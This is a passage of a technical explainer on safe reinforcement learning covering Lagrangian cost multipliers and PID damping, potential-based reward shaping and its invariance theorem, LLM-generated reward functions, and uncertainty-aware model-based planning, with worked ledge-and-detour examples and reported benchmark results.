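Each fall from the ledge has a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.02. Let η be 800. If the robot always takes the ledge, its expected cost is 0.05 and λ rises by 800 × 0.03 = 24. If it always takes the detour, λ falls by 800 × 0.02 = 16. Suppose the robot switches immediately to whichever route is better under the current λ.

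| Round | λ | Better route | Chance of a fall | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Ledge | 5% | +24 |
| 2 | 24 | Ledge | 5% | +24 |
| 3 | 48 | Ledge | 5% | +24 |
| 4 | 72 | Ledge | 5% | +24 |
| 5 | 96 | Ledge | 5% | +24 |
| 6 | 120 | Detour | 0% | −16 |
| 7 | 104 | Detour | 0% | −16 |
| 8 | 88 | Ledge | 5% | +24 |
| 9 | 112 | Detour | 0% | −16 |
| 10 | 96 | Ledge | 5% | +24 |

In round 11, λ is back at 120 and the last five rounds repeat. The robot takes the ledge in two of every five rounds, so its average over time is exactly the 40/60 mixture, with a 2% risk and a return of 12. But it doesn't follow that policy in any single round. If the designer stops training after round 10 and keeps the latest policy, the robot will fall on 5% of trips.

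The multiplier stays close to 100, the penalty at which the two routes tie. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret it as the price of violating the constraint. Here, each extra percentage point of permitted risk raises the best return by 100 × 0.01 = 1, so a budget of 3% instead of 2% would raise it from 12 to 13.

### Why the multiplier lags

Real agents change their policies gradually, which makes the swings worse. Suppose the robot can change its probability of taking the ledge by at most 20 percentage points per round. The multiplier λ again passes 100 after five rounds, but the robot is only starting to switch to the detour and is still over budget, so λ climbs to 144. By the time λ falls below 100, the robot has spent three rounds taking only the detour. It then gradually returns to the ledge, and its risk ends up swinging between 0% and 4% every eight rounds.

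The delay arises because the multiplier adds up past excesses. It keeps rising while the cost exceeds the budget, so it peaks only when the cost is already back at the budget. Control engineers call this integral control, and a delay of a quarter of a cycle is typical of it. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or overshoot in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. The usual convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

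Raising η makes the multiplier respond faster, but Stooke and colleagues found that this lowered returns in a task with a simulated four-legged robot. The multiplier jumped between extremes, and the robot could not learn the task steadily.

### Damping the swings

Stooke and colleagues instead borrowed the PID controller, a standard tool in engineering. It adds two terms to the running sum:

- a proportional term, which depends on the present excess over the budget
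- a derivative term, which responds to a rise in cost since the last update

The proportional term acts immediately and disappears as soon as the cost is back at the budget. If λ in the last example also includes 2,000 times the current excess over the budget, it passes 100 after two rounds instead of five, and the risk eventually swings between 1% and 3% instead of between 0% and 4%.

In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation while returns stayed high, and the derivative term prevented the cost from overshooting the budget. If the designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the right multiplier also grows tenfold, and settings that worked before may fail. To prevent this, they balanced the sizes of the reward and cost updates, which made learning almost identical for rewards that differed by a factor of 100.

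Later comparisons are less favourable. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian methods, even after considerable tuning. Spoor and colleagues trained agents on eight tasks with ten random seeds each and found that no method was consistently best. The table shows two of their navigation tasks, with the average cost in brackets after each return.

| Task and cost limit | Best fixed weight | Ordinary update | PID update |
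|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, limit 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) |
| Reach a goal, limit 25 | 23.8 (25.5) | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) |
| Drive in a circle, limit 10 | 43.4 (3.9) | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) |
| Drive in a circle, limit 25 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) |

In the first row, PID has by far the highest return, but only because its cost reached almost three times the limit. The other two methods lost about three quarters of their return when the limit dropped from 25 to 10. Since this happened even with the best fixed weight, much of the loss probably comes from the tighter limit rather than from how the multiplier changes. The circle task shows no such drop. This study may also understate what PID can do, because it used a proportional setting of 0.0001, while Stooke and colleagues used 0.25 and 1.

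Two methods from 2026 try to remove the lag in other ways. The first, from *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), estimates how the cost drifts as the policy changes and corrects the multiplier for it. It also starts with a loose budget, equal to the agent's current cost, and tightens it smoothly. The paper reports up to 74% fewer violations and up to 67% lower average costs, with competitive rewards. The gradual tightening deliberately allows violations early in training, so the method suits a simulator better than a real robot.

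The other method, ALaM, replaces the single multiplier with a neural network that gives each state its own. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single multiplier makes an agent too cautious in safe places and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. But a network makes the oscillation worse, because a change meant for one state also affects its neighbours. To counter this, ALaM trains the network towards a calculated target for each state and adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation.

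The squared term also breaks the tie between routes. With λ = 100, every mixture of routes scores 12 once the budget is included. An augmented Lagrangian also subtracts a multiple of (0.05p − 0.02)², where p is the probability of taking the ledge. The squared term is zero only at p = 0.4, so the 40/60 mixture becomes the single best policy. No fixed penalty per fall can do this, because the squared term depends on the average fall rate over all trips.

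Zhang, Yang and colleagues combined ALaM with SAC and tested it on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs of 4 million steps each. ALaM had the best overall balance of return and cost, ahead of SAC with an ordinary multiplier, a PID multiplier and an earlier multiplier network. The PID version oscillated less than the ordinary one, but often reduced return. Their proof that ALaM finds the optimal policy assumes that the return is a concave function of the policy and the cost a convex one, which is generally not true in reinforcement learning. The experiments allowed a small amount of cost in each state to keep the agent from becoming too cautious.

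### What penalties offer that shields do not

A penalty only requires a person or sensor to recognise a violation when it happens, whereas a shield needs a model of everything the environment might do. The agent can learn which earlier states, such as driving too fast to stop, lead to a violation. Penalties also work with any learning algorithm, since only the reward changes, and they need no extra computation after training.

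Penalties also make safety part of the policy. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' experiment, a drone trained with a penalty for violations earned a high return without a filter, while a drone that had learned to rely on its filter did not. But the penalised drone broke its limits on most training steps, whereas the filter prevented almost all violations during training. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark that compares several families of safe learning methods, found Lagrangian methods the safest overall, although they struggled to learn the task on robot arms. Penalties are therefore a poor choice where even one accident is unacceptable, and are most useful where training accidents do no harm and nobody has a reliable model.

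Penalties cover only the harms someone thought to penalise. This is a common objection to them, but it also applies to shields, which enforce only the rules their designers wrote down. If a robot loses points only for falling into a pit, it has no reason to avoid knocking over a vase on the way. A shield that only prevents falls into the pit will let the robot break the vase too.

Penalties require the designer to decide how bad each harm is compared with the others, a decision that a simple shield avoids. Nangue Tasse and colleagues give the example that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby. A shield can forbid both. With penalties of 100 for the vase and 1,000 for the baby, the agent treats one broken vase as equivalent to a 10% chance of hitting the baby, so it will accept a 5% chance of hitting the baby to avoid breaking the vase.

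## Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

A penalty makes an agent safe by changing which policy is best. Designers also add rewards to help an agent find the best policy sooner, and these rewards should not change which policy is best. Randløv and Alstrøm made this mistake in 1998 with an agent that had to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving closer but did not penalize it for moving away, so it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward indefinitely.

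Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the problem on a 20 × 20 grid in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. The agent starts in one corner, and the task rewards it only for reaching the opposite corner. The researchers added a reward of 1 for every move right or down, the two directions that lead to the goal. Over 100 episodes, the agent got worse at reaching the goal. With their discount factor of 0.99, stepping right and left forever earns a discounted return of about 50. Walking straight to the goal ends the episode after 38 moves, with a return of about 32, counting a reward of 1 for arriving.

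### The theorem and its proof

A potential is a function Φ that assigns a number to every state, such as minus the distance to the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add the following amount to the reward for every step from s to s′ without changing which policies are optimal:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why, suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its extra rewards, discounted to the start, are

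[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the same happens at every later state. After T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the task does end, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero. Either way the total is −Φ(s₀), which doesn't depend on the agent's actions. Every policy's return from s₀ shifts by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

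With this kind of shaping, an agent learning to ride a bicycle gains nothing by riding in circles. It earns a reward for moving towards the goal but loses that reward when it rides away.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward that isn't potential-based makes a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer who knows nothing about the environment can therefore be sure of preserving the optimal policy only by adding potential-based rewards or multiplying all rewards by a positive constant. In a particular environment, other bonuses may also leave the optimal policy unchanged. For example, a bonus of 3 for stepping onto the detour isn't potential-based, because no later reward cancels it. It raises the detour's return from 10 to 13, which is still less than the ledge's 15. A bonus of 6 would raise it to 16 and change the optimal policy.

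### Potentials as initial guesses

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a potential has the same effect on Q-learning as a different set of starting values. Suppose one agent learns with shaping. A second agent learns without it, but its initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s) in every state s. After the same step, the two agents correct their estimates by a fraction of these errors:

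- First agent: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)
- Second agent: r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The two expressions are equal, so both agents make the same correction and their values still differ by exactly Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't change which action has the highest value. Given the same experience, both agents choose their next action with the same probabilities under all the usual exploration rules.

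A potential is therefore a set of initial guesses, which experience gradually corrects. How quickly the agent learns depends on how good those guesses are. Wiewiora warns that an agent whose initial values are too low may need a number of steps exponential in the number of states and actions to first reach the goal. If the initial values are optimistic and the environment has no randomness, the number of steps grows only polynomially.

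### Why valid shaping cannot make an agent safe

If the best policy under the original reward is unsafe, it is still the best policy after potential-based shaping. Suppose that, in the ledge example, the designer gives the three states along the ledge a potential of −50 and all other states a potential of 0. The robot then receives an extra penalty of 50 when it steps onto the ledge. When it leaves the ledge, the potential rises from −50 to 0, and the robot receives a bonus of 50 that cancels the penalty, even if it leaves by falling into the pit.

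At first the robot may avoid the ledge, because it encounters the shaping penalty before it has learned that a later bonus cancels it. The potential can therefore postpone some falls. Once the robot's estimates are accurate, though, it takes the ledge on every trip and falls on one trip in twenty, as it would without shaping.

| Added reward | Ledge | Detour | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 10 | Ledge |
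| Potential of −50 along the ledge | 15 | 10 | Ledge |
| Potential of 7 at the start | 8 | 3 | Ledge |
| "Potential" of −1000 in the pit | −35 | 10 | Detour |
| Bonus of 6 for stepping onto the detour | 15 | 16 | Detour |

In the first three rows the ledge is better by exactly 5, as it would be with any other valid potential. The potential in the fourth row breaks the rule about final states. The robot loses 1,000 when it falls, and since the episode ends there, no later step cancels the loss. At a 5% risk, this lowers the ledge's return by 50. The potential therefore acts as an ordinary penalty of 1,000, well above the threshold of 100 from the previous section. If the episode continued for one more step to a state with potential 0, that step would add the 1,000 back and the ledge would again be the best route.

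Designers can also break this rule by accident. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the rule also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short. Suppose trips end after 30 steps and the last state before the goal on the detour has a potential of 50. If the program doesn't reset this potential at the time limit, a robot that waits there until the trip ends earns a total of −30 + 50 = 20, more than it can get by either route.

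Potentials preserve the order of all policies, so the best safe policy stays the same. The safety requirement still lowers the best achievable return by 5. A designer can therefore leave safety to a shield, a cost budget or a large enough penalty, and use a potential only to speed up learning.

### When prior knowledge provably saves samples

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* reports in its abstract that potentials based on distances or subgoals can greatly reduce learning time. An ideal potential would be the best achievable return from each state. In the ledge example, this is 15 at the start and 16, 17 and 18 along the ledge, so each of the first three steps on that route has a shaped reward of −1 + 1 = 0. Stepping onto the detour leads to a state worth 11, so its shaped reward is −1 + 11 − 15 = −5. The robot can therefore tell after one step that the detour is worse. This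 potential would greatly reduce exploration, but it would also lead the robot to the dangerous route sooner.

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, prove that even rough knowledge of these values can reduce the number of samples needed. They start from UCBVI, an algorithm for environments with finitely many states and episodes of H steps. UCBVI adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried. The bonus allows for the possibility that an action leads to the highest return possible in H steps, and it shrinks as data accumulate. So the agent explores everywhere, including places that a person could have ruled out.

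Their version, UCBVI-Shaped, also receives a guess Ṽ(s) of the best return achievable from each state. The proof assumes that the true best return is never more than β times the guess, for some number β of at least 1. The algorithm uses the guess in two ways:

- It scales the exploration bonus to the guess instead of to H, so the bonus is smaller where little reward is available.
- It caps its estimate of each state's value at βṼ(s).

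Suppose the guess for a corridor is 3 and β is 2. The corridor can't be worth more than 6, so an agent that has learned how to get 10 elsewhere has no reason to explore it further.

With high probability, the agent's regret is at most the sum of two terms, up to a constant factor. The first depends on the quality of the guess and grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes. The second grows with the square root of that number, as in ordinary UCBVI, but depends only on the states the guess could not rule out. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle, a guess that rules out the wrong half would halve the number of states to search.

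The guarantee depends on the assumption about β. If βṼ(s) is too low for a state on the best route, the cap can keep the agent from finding that route. A larger β makes this less likely but rules out fewer states. Gupta and colleagues show that the algorithm can learn a suitable β during training. Because the algorithm doesn't add a potential difference to the reward, the theorem shows that approximate values can save samples, but not that every potential does.

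### Making up for the difficulty of safety rules

A safety rule can make a task harder to learn by adding steps. Suppose an agent has to drive a car out of a car park but must not drive until the gate is open. It has to learn to press the gate button first, and it gets no reward until it has driven out. Each further rule of this kind makes the sequence of actions that earns the reward longer and harder to find by chance. Shields often speed up learning by preventing accidents, but they don't help an agent find such a sequence.

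The planning for potential (P4P) algorithm derives its potential from the game used to build the shield. For each state, it computes the smallest number of safe moves in this game to a goal that the designer describes in symbols, such as "the car is outside". The potential is a constant c times the drop in this number since the start. For example, the car starts three moves from its goal and opening the gate leaves two, so the potential rises from 0 to c. The shield still blocks every unsafe action. An inaccurate goal description can slow learning but can't change which safe policy is best.

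In a grid world where the agent had to visit four areas in order while avoiding forbidden squares, P4P found the best route well before either an ordinary shielded agent or an unshielded one. In a harder test, a simulated bank adviser with 38 possible actions had to recommend a product in as few turns as possible while following six rules drawn from a real regulatory document. P4P's advantage grew as rules were added. With all six in force, an ordinary shielded agent had 0% accuracy after 30,000 training dialogues, while a shielded agent with P4P was about as accurate as an agent that ignored the rules.

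The experiment also included agents that received the potential but had no shield. All of them broke the rules, as we would expect from the invariance theorem when breaking the rules earns more reward.

### When potentials slow learning down

The evidence is less favourable where the potential guides the learning of safe behaviour itself. *RECREG* trains a backup policy to minimise the chance of a violation, and one of its experiments added potentials to the cost that this policy learns from. The task was a grid world with a safety rule whose automaton has 22 states. The experiment compared two potentials:

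- The "automated" potential was higher the closer the automaton was to a violation. It made learning slightly unstable, and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy.
- The "cycle-based" potential was the number of automaton steps needed to get back to the initial state. It made learning more stable, and the agent reached the best result.

The difference was larger for a Q-learning agent with a fixed penalty weight. Its policy collapsed to the safest one available, which earned no reward, under the automated potential, but both safety and task performance improved under the cycle-based potential. *RECREG* concludes that small changes in the cost can upset the balance between reward and penalty in such methods.

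These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged but doesn't limit how long an agent takes to find it. Wiewiora's result implies that a misleading potential has the same effect as misleading initial values, which the agent may not have corrected by the time training stops.

The formulas in *RECREG* also don't meet the theorem's conditions. The backup policy's costs are undiscounted until a violation occurs, but the shaping term multiplies the next potential by a γ below 1. The potentials in the proof therefore no longer cancel, which leaves a small credit of (1 − γ) times the potential for each intermediate safe state the agent visits. With the automated potential, this credit is largest close to a violation. The cycle-based potential is infinite in unsafe states, so it acts as a penalty, like the −1000 in the pit, and this may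 be partly why it helped. A single grid world is too little evidence to separate these explanations.

A potential can also fail because of its size. Müller and Kudenko tested the ideal potential, the best achievable return from each state, on a 25 × 25 grid. The agent learned quickly when all Q-values started at 0 or 0.01, but when they started at 1 or −1, it had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. With a start of 1, every action looks worse than the untried ones once the agent has tried it, so the agent has to try everything, possibly several times. With a start of −1, even a poor action looks better than an untried one, so the agent keeps repeating it.

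Multiplying the potential by a larger number doesn't solve this, because the potential has to drop to zero at the goal. If the state just before the goal has a potential of 50, the robot's final step has a shaped reward of −1 + 20 − 50 = −31. Reaching the goal then looks like a mistake until the robot has learned that the earlier steps earned the 50. Discounting can also penalize progress. With γ = 0.99, raising the potential from 50 to 50.4 gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 50.4 − 50, or about −0.1.

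Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every non-final state, which changes the reward for each ordinary step by a fixed amount b. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill and loses 1 point per step, only b = 0 and b = 1 led to reliable solutions, and b = 1, which cancels the loss per step, worked best. In Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 point for every step it keeps a pole upright, every positive b they tried ruined performance. By the theorem, all of these shifts leave the best policy unchanged, but the choice of b can determine whether the agent succeeds within a realistic amount of training.

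### Exploration bonuses that depend on the action

Many agents receive a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which can distract them from the task. Several methods change this bonus so that it preserves the best policy, typically by subtracting it later. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are very rare. None did better than the plain bonus. One of them subtracts all the bonuses at the end of the episode. Because later rewards are discounted, it must subtract far more than the original bonus to cancel it. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, cancelling a bonus from the first step means subtracting about 23,000 times as much.

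Their own method, ADOPS, lets the total bonus depend on the agent's actions. It estimates the value of each action with and without the bonus, and adjusts the bonus only where the bonus would change which action is best. In the ledge example, it would cut a bonus of 6 for taking the detour to just under 5, so the ledge would remain slightly better. These bonuses need not come from a potential. This does not contradict Ng and colleagues' necessity result, because ADOPS uses information about the values in the particular environment.

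All versions of ADOPS beat the three earlier methods on Montezuma's Revenge, and a version that phased in the corrections gradually also beat the plain bonus. The proof that ADOPS leaves the best policy unchanged assumes accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that settles only on stable policies. Harutyunyan and colleagues had earlier proposed a way to convert any reward into a potential, but Forbes and colleagues report that later work found it could change the optimal policy.

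### Rewards that language models write

Designing a potential by hand takes expertise, so researchers have begun to use AI models instead. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) give a small vision-language model pairs of images from a robot's training and ask which is closer to the goal. A neural network then learns a potential from the answers.

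They tested the method on seven tasks with simulated robot arms, such as opening a drawer or a microwave. The model chose the right image in 48% to 75% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the same side. Agents trained with the potential learned faster than agents trained with only the task's own reward, though the gain was slight in the two tasks where the model was no better than chance. In three of the five tasks where it did better than chance, adding a reward learned from such answers without converting it into a potential difference interfered with learning a good policy.

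In a separate door-opening test, a program that always gave the wrong answer replaced the model. The agents still learned the task. They were slower at first than agents without shaping but did better in the end, perhaps because even a wrong potential made them explore more.

Language models can also write the reward function as program code, usually without a potential to protect the best policy. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write rewards for a set of grid worlds and simulated robots. In one grid world, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One of the generated functions gave 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, the same mistake as in the bicycle example almost three decades earlier, and solved the task only about 5% of the time.

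The table shows success rates in two of the grid worlds, averaged over ten training runs. In the refined version, the language model could revise its code up to three times after receiving the results of short training runs and warnings about common errors.

| Reward | Key and door | Crossing a room with lava |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 2.3% | 64.4% |
| Written in one attempt | 58.3% | 38.2% |
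| Refined | 97.6% | 54.4% |
| Written by a person | 100.0% | 63.1% |

The generated rewards helped greatly in the key-and-door task, where an untrained agent almost never reaches the goal by chance. In the room with lava, where the agent already did fairly well, the average fell, although results varied widely between runs. Wang and colleagues also used Haiku and two stronger models to compare refined rewards with rewards written in a single attempt with the same instructions and warnings. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so much of the benefit may come from better instructions rather than the revisions.

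## Planning with a model that estimates its own uncertainty

Most shields need a model of the environment before training starts, and an agent that learns from penalties usually has to do some harm before it learns to avoid it. An agent can also learn its own model from the data it collects, and test plans in it before trying them in the real environment. A model learned from little data will be wrong in places, so in uncertainty-aware planning the agent also estimates where its model may be wrong and avoids plans that those errors could make unsafe.

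### The planning loop

The agent repeats these steps:

1. Fit a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the present state and action, to all the data so far.
2. Estimate how far off each prediction could be.
3. Simulate many candidate plans in the model.
4. Reject plans that might be unsafe, or lower their scores.
5. Carry out the best remaining plan, or only its first action.
6. Add the results to the data and start again.

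Some agents make a new plan at every step. Others use the simulations to train a policy, which then acts without planning.

Steps 2 and 4 are necessary because a search for the best plan tends to favor plans that rely on the model's mistakes. If a faulty model predicts that the robot can walk straight across the pit, that route scores better than any route that would work, so the planner chooses it. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) calls this model exploitation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that it can make even a slightly wrong model dangerous.

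### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose the robot has crossed one ledge 1,000 times and fallen 50 times, which puts the risk of falling close to 5%. It has crossed a second ledge only 10 times and has never fallen. The best single guess for the second ledge is a risk of 0%, but the true risk could be much higher. Even if the risk were 26%, the robot would have a 5% chance of crossing safely ten times in a row.

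The uncertainty on the first ledge is aleatoric, meaning it comes from randomness in the environment and more data won't reduce it. On the second ledge it is mostly epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of data.

A safe planner has to account for both kinds of uncertainty. If the robot may fall on at most 2% of trips, it can take the first ledge on 40% of them. If it assumes a 26% risk of falling from the second ledge, it can take that one on only about 8% of trips. An agent that considered only epistemic uncertainty would treat the first ledge as safe, because it has little such uncertainty there. If it considered only aleatoric uncertainty, it would cross the second ledge on every trip.

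Only epistemic uncertainty matters for exploration. Another crossing of the first ledge would teach the robot almost nothing. If it crossed the second ledge 149 times without falling, that would show with 95% confidence that the risk of a fall is below 2% per crossing.

Exploration methods often add epistemic uncertainty to a plan's score, while cautious planners subtract it. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for uncertainty about rewards, dynamics and long-term values. On simulated robot-arm tasks, its agent needed fewer interactions on average than agents that planned without the bonus. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches in an agent that is optimistic about unknown dynamics when it explores and pessimistic when it checks the safety constraint.

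### Ensembles and Gaussian processes

An ensemble is a group of neural networks, often five, that learn the same task from different random starting weights or different resamples of the data. If f₁ to f_M are the networks' predictions, the usual formulas for their mean and disagreement are

μ(s, a) = (1/M) Σ f_m(s, a)

u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

Suppose five networks predict that the robot's next step will leave it −20, −5, 0, 10 and 15 cm from the middle of the ledge. The mean is 0 and the variance, u, is 150 cm², which is a standard deviation of about 12 cm. With enough data the networks should agree, and u should be close to zero.

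In a probabilistic ensemble, each network predicts a normal distribution instead of a single value. The predicted variance represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between the networks' means represents epistemic uncertainty. On a well-measured slippery ledge, all five networks might predict a mean of 0 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm.

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that assumes similar inputs have similar outputs. A function called the kernel, k(z, z′), measures how similar two state-action pairs are. The variance of the prediction at z is

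σ²(z) = k(z, z) − **k**(z)ᵀ (K + σ_w² I)⁻¹ **k**(z)

Here **k**(z) lists the similarities between z and each data point, K contains the similarities among the data points, σ_w² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. With a single data point z₁, the formula becomes k(z, z) − k(z, z₁)² / (k(z₁, z₁) + σ_w²). If k(z, z) is 1 everywhere and the noise variance is 0.1, the formula gives a variance of 0.09 at the data point, 0.77 where the similarity to it is 0.5, and 1 where the similarity is 0.

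Gaussian processes also come with a confidence bound. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a known result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics f satisfy

|f(z) − μ_n(z)| ≤ β_n σ_n(z)

for every z and after every episode n. The result requires a kernel that suits the environment and a known limit on how complicated the dynamics are. Ensembles have no comparable guarantee, but they can handle larger problems, because the computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points.

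### Lowering the score of uncertain plans

The simplest way to use the estimate is to subtract a multiple of it from each plan's score. Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, did this with the cross-entropy method, a search that repeatedly samples plans and concentrates on the better ones. At each time step, their agent does the following:

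1. It samples 200 plans of 10 actions each from a normal distribution.
2. It simulates each plan with 12 copies of the current state. Each copy uses one of four networks for the whole plan, so the copies drift apart where the networks disagree.
3. It measures the variance between the copies and divides it by the usual variance for that many steps ahead, because predictions always spread out over time. The average is the plan's uncertainty, ω.
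4. It scores each plan as its predicted reward minus βω.
5. It keeps the best 30% of the plans, fits a new normal distribution to them and samples again, for five rounds in total.
6. It carries out the first action of the resulting plan and starts over.

Radic Webster and Flach tested this on the pole-balancing task Cartpole. They deleted all training data in which the pole leaned more than 6 degrees to one side, to leave the networks untrained on those states. With the penalty, the agent spent less time in those states, and its results varied less across three runs. It also received less reward, and β controlled the trade-off.

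In this experiment, "unsafe" meant only "unfamiliar". If leaning further was harmless, the method reduced the agent's reward without making it any safer. The agent could not have learned whether leaning further was harmless, because the researchers did not let it collect new data.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) adds the uncertainty to the safety cost instead. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a policy that is safe but performs poorly, such as one that always takes the detour. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the safe policy took over after the action. If the total reaches the budget, the safe policy takes over immediately.

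The pessimistic estimate adds λ‖σ(s, a)‖ to the cost of every simulated step, where σ is the model's epistemic uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a large enough λ, the estimate is at least as high as the cost under the worst plausible model. SOOPER then stays within its expected-cost budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the starting policy is safe and the confidence bounds hold.

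The λ in the proof is

λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √d)β/σ_w

where C is the larger of the highest possible cost and a bound on the kernel, d is the number of state variables and σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, d = 4, β = 2 and σ_w = 0.1, λ is 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add about 6 to the cost of a single step. An agent with this λ would need an extremely accurate model before it could do anything except follow the safe policy.

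### Planning for the worst plausible model

Instead of adding a penalty, the agent can require a plan to meet the constraint in every model that the data still allow:

max J_C(π, f) ≤ d, over all plausible models f

J_C(π, f) is the expected cost of policy π in model f, and d is the budget. Suppose five models estimate the risk of falling from the ledge at 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 7%, and d is 2%. An agent that plans for the average, 5%, would take the ledge on 40% of trips. An agent that plans for 7% would take it on 29%, which lowers its return from 12 to 11.4 if the true risk is 5%. But if the true risk is 7%, the first agent falls on 2.8% of trips and exceeds the budget.

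As, Krause and Sukhija (2024), in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, apply this rule to agents that see only camera images. Their algorithm, CERL, evaluates each policy in every model of an ensemble and uses the highest cost. It then maximises

J(π) + η log(−J_C(π))

where J is the expected return and J_C is the worst-case cost minus the budget, so −J_C is the remaining slack. (The paper prints a minus sign before η, which would reward the agent for using up its slack.) As the slack approaches zero, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity. A Lagrange multiplier rises only after the agent has gone over budget, but this log-barrier discourages the agent before it gets there.

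The barrier itself lowers the return slightly. If the ledge has a known risk of 5% and η = 1, the best policy takes the ledge on 20% of trips and returns 11 instead of 12. With η = 0.1, it takes the ledge on 38% of trips and returns 11.9.

As and colleagues tested CERL on three Safety Gym navigation tasks with extra obstacles, using five random seeds and 5 million steps per run. They compared it with CPO and with LAMBDA, an earlier algorithm that also plans for the worst model but uses an augmented Lagrangian.

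| Algorithm | Cost during training | Result after 5 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| CERL | Within budget throughout | Better than CPO |
| LAMBDA | Over budget for about 1.5 million steps | Better than CPO, and slightly better than CERL on one task |
| CPO | Over budget for about 1.5 million steps | Lowest |

LAMBDA is also pessimistic, so pessimism alone did not keep training safe. As and colleagues think the log-barrier made much of the difference, though CERL also had better uncertainty estimates. They acknowledge that the barrier's theoretical assumptions, including a safe starting policy, are hard to meet in practice. CERL limits only the expected cost, so individual violations can still happen.

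### Stronger methods from 2026

Checking every plausible model is usually impossible because there are infinitely many. Vignola and colleagues draw a finite number of models at random from a Gaussian process and require the policy to stay slightly under budget in all of them. This works if at least one sampled model is close to the true one. If each draw has probability p of being close enough, the agent needs at least log δ / log(1 − p) draws to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ.

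The lower bound for p is exp(−d(B²/2 + φ)), where d is the number of state variables, B limits how far the true dynamics may differ from the initial guess, and φ grows as the required match gets closer. With d = 4, B = 1 and φ = 2, the bound is about 1 in 22,000, so the agent would need about 66,000 models for 95% confidence. In the experiments, an agent with 30 models stayed within its limits in two tasks that involve swinging up a pole, while an agent that checked only the average model broke them in both.

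They also tested a version that uses five neural networks, though the theoretical guarantee does not cover it. In one test, it controlled a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres. It started from 25,000 time steps of real driving data and then practised for 75 episodes, in three runs. It stayed within a budget that allowed light bumps and improved on the policy it started with. The same algorithm using only the average prediction had higher collision costs. On five simulated benchmarks, the five-network version stayed safe throughout training in all 25 runs per task and earned higher rewards than the other safe methods, including SOOPER.

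*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) treats entering a region where the model is uncertain as a failure, like an accident. Its agent trains a safety filter in simulation to avoid both. On a Cartpole task with a goal to reach and on a simulated walking robot, the agent had at least 100 times fewer failures than a Lagrangian method, an earlier learned filter and a model-based agent without safety measures. On Cartpole, it had at most one failure per run.

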